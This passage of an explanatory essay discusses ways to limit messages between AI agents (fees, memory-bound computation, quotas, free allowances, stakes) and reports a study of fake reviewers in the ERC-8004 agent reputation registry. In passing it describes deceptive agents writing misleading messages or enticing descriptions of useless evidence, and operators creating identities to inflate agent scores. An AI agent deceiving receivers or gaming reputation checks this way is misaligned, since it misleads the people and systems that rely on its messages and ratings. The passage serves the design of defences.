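One objection is that charges favor the rich. A large company can pay $1.60 to send a misleading message, while a small supplier with useful facts may not be able to. Hammond and colleagues raise a broader concern, which they call "agentic inequality", that those who can afford stronger agents, or more of them, may be able to out-persuade everyone else.

Requiring senders to do a computation seems fairer than charging them money, but senders with faster machines finish sooner. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* narrows that gap with problems whose solving time depends more on memory access than on processor speed. An old television set-top box took only about four times as long to solve them as a workstation with a clock speed 13 times higher. This helps people with slow computers, but a rich sender can still buy more machines.

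A better reply is to give every sender a free allowance that covers ordinary messages and charge only for messages beyond it. Sharing the revenue, as in Van Zandt's model, would also compensate poorer senders. Refundable deposits help less than they seem to, because a small supplier still needs the money up front.

### Quotas and necessary evidence

Quotas can also exclude text the receiver needs, such as the error log. A truthful agent may need more words than a deceptive one if the truth is complicated.

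One way to fit long evidence within a quota is to keep it in a file and count only the sender's description of it. The receiver could also grant more space on request. The file approach works if the receiver can tell from the descriptions which files are worth opening. A dishonest sender would write an enticing description of useless material, so the receiver also needs to limit how much it reads.

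### New identities and free allowances

The remaining objection is that operators can get around quotas and free allowances, like any per-agent limit, by creating new identities. This doesn't help them against a flat price per token paid in advance, because splitting a message among ten identities doesn't lower the total price. But if every sender received an equal refund, operators could make money by registering more senders.

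Experience with ERC-8004 suggests this is a practical problem. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to May 2026. They flagged reviewers as probable fakes if the same source had first funded their accounts.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviews | Median cost of moving a score across 90 |
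|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

A shared funding source doesn't prove shared control, so some of these reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, and about 94% of reviewers on Base had no record of the kind of payment a customer would make. The standard's one safeguard stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around it by opening a new account.

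Several papers propose ways to make extra identities expensive. *AgentCity* would require a registration stake of 10% of a task's value, so ten identities would lock up the full value. But a sender that expects its stake back loses only the use of the money, so the stake deters it only if the system can detect that the ten identities belong to the same sender. *Anduin* (2026) bases reputation on payments that agents have already made, with rules meant to force a faker to spend real money. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a network of trust between participants to limit how much money fake providers can attract.

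An allowance for each operator would avoid the problem, but only if the system can identify the operator. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that every agent in a market, including those created by other agents, have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified person or company. Ten agents with one owner would then share one allowance. This would suit a company's purchasing system, where suppliers already have contracts. It would be much harder to impose on an open network where anyone can register an agent, and an owner could still use shell companies to collect several allowances.
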